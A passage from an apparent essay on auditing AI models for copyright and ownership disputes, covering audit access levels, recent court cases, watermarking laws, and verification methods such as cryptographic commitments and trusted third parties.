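Casper and colleagues argue against purely black-box audits because of what queries can't show. One bad answer proves that a model can give it, but no finite number of good answers proves that it can't, unless the auditor makes further assumptions. The auditor also can't study the model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. They add that auditors may need the training data to judge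 whether a developer complied with copyright law.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, look for the minimum access that makes an audit meaningful. They consider access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's design without its parameters, and the trained model. The same data or design can produce models that behave very differently, so only the trained model gives conclusive evidence about the system people use. Black-box access is the weakest form of access to that model, and they compare it to crash-testing a car without inspecting its parts. Such access exposes few trade secrets and lets auditors try situations that haven't arisen yet and use the same test on models with different designs.

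The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests can't reveal a developer's intentions or working practices, and that an auditor may also need log-probabilities or other information. They propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test. In an ownership dispute, for example, a judge could presume that the suspect model is independent and make the owner prove otherwise. Once the judge sets an acceptable false-positive rate, the owner can work out whether text answers are enough to meet it.

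Their claim that black-box audit results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice is too strong for a dispute with a dishonest host. A host that recognises the verifier's questions can send them to a different model, much as a carmaker could strengthen only the car it knew the inspectors would crash.

API access suits claims about a system's behaviour. A songwriter who says that a chatbot gives out protected lyrics needs to know what customers receive with any filters in place, and so does a customer who wants to know whether an API watermarks its text.

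The case for access beyond the API is stronger when an owner claims that one model is a copy of another, because tests that compare the models' weights are far more accurate than tests that use only the API.

When a novelist claims that a developer trained a model on a particular novel, the claim is about the training data itself. Cen and Alur's objection to relying on training data, that it can't show how a model will behave, therefore doesn't apply.

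### What has persuaded courts?

In most recent AI copyright cases, nobody had to infer from a chatbot's answers that the developer had trained on the works in dispute.

| Case | Did the developer train on the works? | What the outputs showed | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadrey v. Meta (California, June 2025) | Yes | At most 50 words and punctuation marks from the plaintiffs' books | Fair use, on the evidence presented |
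| Getty Images v. Stability AI (London, November 2025) | Yes | No evidence that the model had memorised Getty's works | The model is not an infringing copy |
| GEMA v. OpenAI (Munich, November 2025) | Yes, both sides agreed | Song lyrics, often word for word | Mostly for GEMA; OpenAI has appealed |
| ANI v. OpenAI (Delhi, July 2026) | Yes, both sides agreed | No word-for-word articles | Temporary injunction refused; case continues |
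| GEMA v. Suno (Munich, July 2026) | Yes | Recognisable music | Mostly for GEMA; not final |
| Like Company v. Google (EU Court of Justice) | No evidence that it did | Answers that drew on news articles found online | Adviser's opinion in November 2026; no ruling yet |

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, used very simple prompts to ask ChatGPT for the lyrics of nine songs, including the chorus of "Atemlos", and compared the answers with the originals. The Munich Regional Court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were long and complex. According to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, the comparison convinced the court that the models had memorised the songs, even though it did not know the specific training data.

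Both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics for training, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. The prompts were therefore needed only to show that the models had retained the lyrics. OpenAI argues that its models learn statistical relationships and don't store copies that users can simply call up, as Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reports. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending before Munich's higher regional court.

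GEMA designed its test of Suno, a music generator, so that the court could look for musical features that the prompts hadn't provided. The prompts contained each song's lyrics, title and style but nothing about its melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement, according to the court's press release, which the German software company DATEV published. This avoids the problem with *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, whose prompts included long summaries of the passages they were meant to extract.

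The Indian news agency ANI had much less success, failing to get a single word-for-word copy even though it told ChatGPT to reproduce articles "exactly". Most of the articles were also newer than the models' training data, as The Decoder's *Delhi High Court hands OpenAI a win* explains. The judge's preliminary view was that ChatGPT had retrieved them from the web while answering. A rights holder who wants evidence of training should therefore turn off web search where possible and ask about works from before the training cut-off.

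Retrieval is also central to the first case on generative AI to reach the EU's top court. The Hungarian publisher Like Company says that Google trained Gemini on its articles and reused them in answers. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, recommended that it not answer the questions about training. He considered them hypothetical because there was no evidence that Google had trained on these articles, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*. But he thought that a chatbot's answers could infringe a publisher's rights if they recognisably reused so much of an article's wording that readers no longer needed the original. A publisher can look for such answers without seeing the training data.

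The European Publishers Council's *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism's Expense* (2026) objects that publishers lack the information to establish whether AI companies have used their work, and that a lack of evidence doesn't mean no use occurred. According to Landauro and Foo's *Setback for Google* (2026), the opinion doesn't bind the court, which will rule in the coming months.

The Munich and London courts reached opposite conclusions about whether a model contained copies. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) attributes the difference mainly to the evidence. Getty didn't claim or prove that the image generator had memorised any of its works. According to the London judgment, the training collection was about 64,000 times the size of the model (about 220 terabytes against 3.44 gigabytes). The model therefore couldn't have stored every image, but it could have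 stored a few, and the judge accepted that memorisation can happen.

In the Kadrey case, Meta had trained on the plaintiffs' books, but their expert couldn't get any of its models to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from them, even with prompts designed to defeat the safeguards.

### Logs and training data in the New York Times case

A court order can reveal much more than an API, as news publishers' case against OpenAI and Microsoft shows. The *New York Times* sued in December 2023, and other publishers joined later. They first asked for 120 million of the tens of billions of ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI had kept, then accepted its offer of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search that sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works.

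In January 2026, Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over all 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, explains that even conversations with no copied text could show whether ChatGPT competes with newspapers. That matters for fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission.

In March, the court ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter against reproducing protected books and articles. Someone who starts testing now can query only the filtered service, so old logs may be the only record of what ChatGPT gave users before the filter.

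According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI says its expert found 24 word-for-word reproductions in the sample of 20 million conversations. That is about one in 830,000, though at the same rate 20 billion conversations would contain about 24,000. The figure comes from OpenAI's own brief, and the court hasn't ruled on it. It is also a poor measure of how much the models had memorised, because few people ask a chatbot to reproduce newspaper articles.

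Even with a court order, an outsider depends on the company to keep its records and search them properly. In July, the publishers asked the judge to sanction OpenAI, alleging that it had misrepresented for two years how well it could search its training data and logs. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026). In August, it opposed sanctions that could stop it from relying on the 20 million conversations, as Moreno (2026) reports in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*.

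The training data provided the most direct evidence. According to a publishers' brief unsealed in September, the datasets for one stage of training contained more than 91,692 copies of protected articles from three of the plaintiffs. Another dataset, based on the web archive Common Crawl, contained more than two million documents from the *Times* website. Qubit's *Nyilvánosságra került, hogy egy Microsoft-vezető szerint az AI-modellek lopásra épülnek* (2026) gives these figures. A membership test could not produce such a count through an API.

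Internal documents can also provide evidence about intent, which Cen and Alur list among the things that black-box tests miss. The brief cites an internal document that describes a trick for getting round the *Times* paywall. OpenAI says it didn't bypass paywalls and used a blocklist to filter out the publishers' websites. It also argues more broadly that training on articles was fair use.

This kind of access is slow and expensive. The judge still hadn't ruled on November 2 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*), and a decision isn't likely before 2027 (NDTV, *New York Times Alleges Microsoft, OpenAI Knew Using News Content Was Theft*). By July, the *Times* had spent more than $28 million on lawsuits against AI companies, and few novelists could afford even a small fraction of that.

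### What right would a copied model infringe?

Papers often present model watermarks as "copyright protection" for models, but it is unsettled whether copyright protects a model's weights at all. Copyright generally requires human creativity, while software calculates the weights automatically. A developer might argue that people made creative choices about the data and the design, and an opponent could reply that the weights don't express those choices. The Munich and London rulings don't settle this, because the courts considered whether a model contained other people's works, not whether the model was itself a protected work.

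An owner may therefore do better with a contract or trade secret claim. A contract can forbid copying or distillation even if copyright doesn't, but it normally binds only the people who agreed to it. If a customer leaks a model, the owner can probably sue that customer for breach of contract, but not a stranger who later downloads the file.

Trade-secret law can sometimes apply to the stranger too, if they knew or should have known that someone had taken the weights improperly. But it offers little to a developer that publishes its weights and wants only credit, because the weights are no longer secret. Such a developer has to rely on its licence, which may be enforceable only as a contract if copyright doesn't cover the weights.

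For these claims, a fingerprint or watermark can help show that two models are related, but the owner also has to show who accepted the contract or how the defendant got the weights. That evidence is more likely to be in account records, emails and download logs.

### What do marking laws give outsiders?

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026, although an amendment gave systems already on the market a few more months to comply. It requires companies that provide systems for generating text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form that makes it detectable as artificial. The marks must be effective, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input are exempt.

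The article doesn't specify who must be able to run the detector. A voluntary code of practice adds some details. Under its first draft, from December 2025, companies would combine several kinds of mark, such as metadata and a hidden watermark, and provide a free detector or checking service. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI still had no public detector for text in October 2026.

California's AI Transparency Act is more specific about detection. It requires providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to offer a free public tool that checks whether their own system made or altered an image, video or audio recording. A 2025 amendment delayed the start date from January 1, 2026 to August 2, 2026. The law doesn't cover text, such as student essays.

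At most, these rules give outsiders black-box access to a detector, not access to the watermark key, the model's weights or the training data. A separate part of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but the summary doesn't have to list individual books. A novelist may therefore learn only that the data included books.

### Access without handing over the weights

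An auditor can study a model's internals while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In one arrangement that Casper and colleagues describe, the auditor writes a test using a mock model and mock data, and the developer runs it on the real ones. In an ownership dispute, the test could calculate a fingerprint from the weights and return only the fingerprint.

This needs fairly little computing, but the auditor has to trust the host to run the program on the right model and report the result honestly. A neutral expert could supervise the run. The developer needs to know that the results won't give away too much. Casper and colleagues warn that some calculations based on the weights could let an auditor reconstruct them, though sharing a few weights may be harmless. They suggest a process for settling objections to particular requests.

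An auditor who needs to explore more freely could work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear facilities on site, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Financial auditors, who also see sensitive information, work under confidentiality agreements and laws on conflicts of interest. On-site audits mainly require skilled people's time, and the developer still has to trust the auditors not to pass on what they learn. Casper and colleagues point out that the developer's own employees may be a greater risk, because rival companies regularly recruit them.

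If neither side wants to show the other its weights, both can give them to a trusted third party, who runs a test such as SELF and reports only how closely the models match. A 7-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes up 14 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick, so storage is hardly an obstacle. It is harder to find someone with the necessary skills whom both sides trust to keep the files safe.

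For open models, Liu and colleagues, in their paper on the incentives for watermarking, suggest that a sharing platform such as Hugging Face could act as the neutral party. It would store verified watermark information and ownership records, which would make it harder to invent a claim later. Users would have to trust the platform, and it could do nothing about a model whose owner never registered it.

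The third party also needs to know that the host has handed over the model it really runs, because a dishonest host could submit an innocent model for inspection and keep the stolen one behind its API. To allow a check, the host can first publish a cryptographic commitment to its weights, as the owner does for a trigger set in Adi and colleagues' scheme. The third party then compares the committed weights with the owner's. When a customer later receives an answer from the API, the host can prove in zero knowledge that the answer came from the committed weights, without showing the customer those weights.

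Such a proof takes far more computation than the answer itself, but the host doesn't have to prove every answer. Suppose it secretly uses another model for 10% of requests. If a verifier picks 50 answers at random and then asks for proofs, the chance that at least one came from the other model is

$$1 - 0.9^{50} \approx 99.5\%$$

The host can't know in advance which answers the verifier will pick, so it has to record its settings and random choices in order to repeat each calculation exactly. The customer no longer has to trust the host about which model answered. But the proof doesn't show who trained the committed weights, so the customer still has to trust the third party's comparison.

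Secure hardware is an alternative that adds much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. A protected chip can measure the software and weights that a server has loaded and sign the result, which a customer can compare with the published commitment. But the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that the host, which has physical control of the machine, hasn't tampered with it.

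Training data is harder to check. A neutral expert could search it for a novel and report only whether the text is there, which would protect other people's data and the developer's secrets. The New York court used similar safeguards for ChatGPT conversations: a limited sample, removal of identifying details and an order restricting how the parties could use the material. But a search can't find data that a developer has deleted or left out. Proving that the dataset is complete would mean verifying the whole training run, which would take far more work than verifying a few answers. The expert would probably have to rely on purchase records, download logs and sworn testimony instead.
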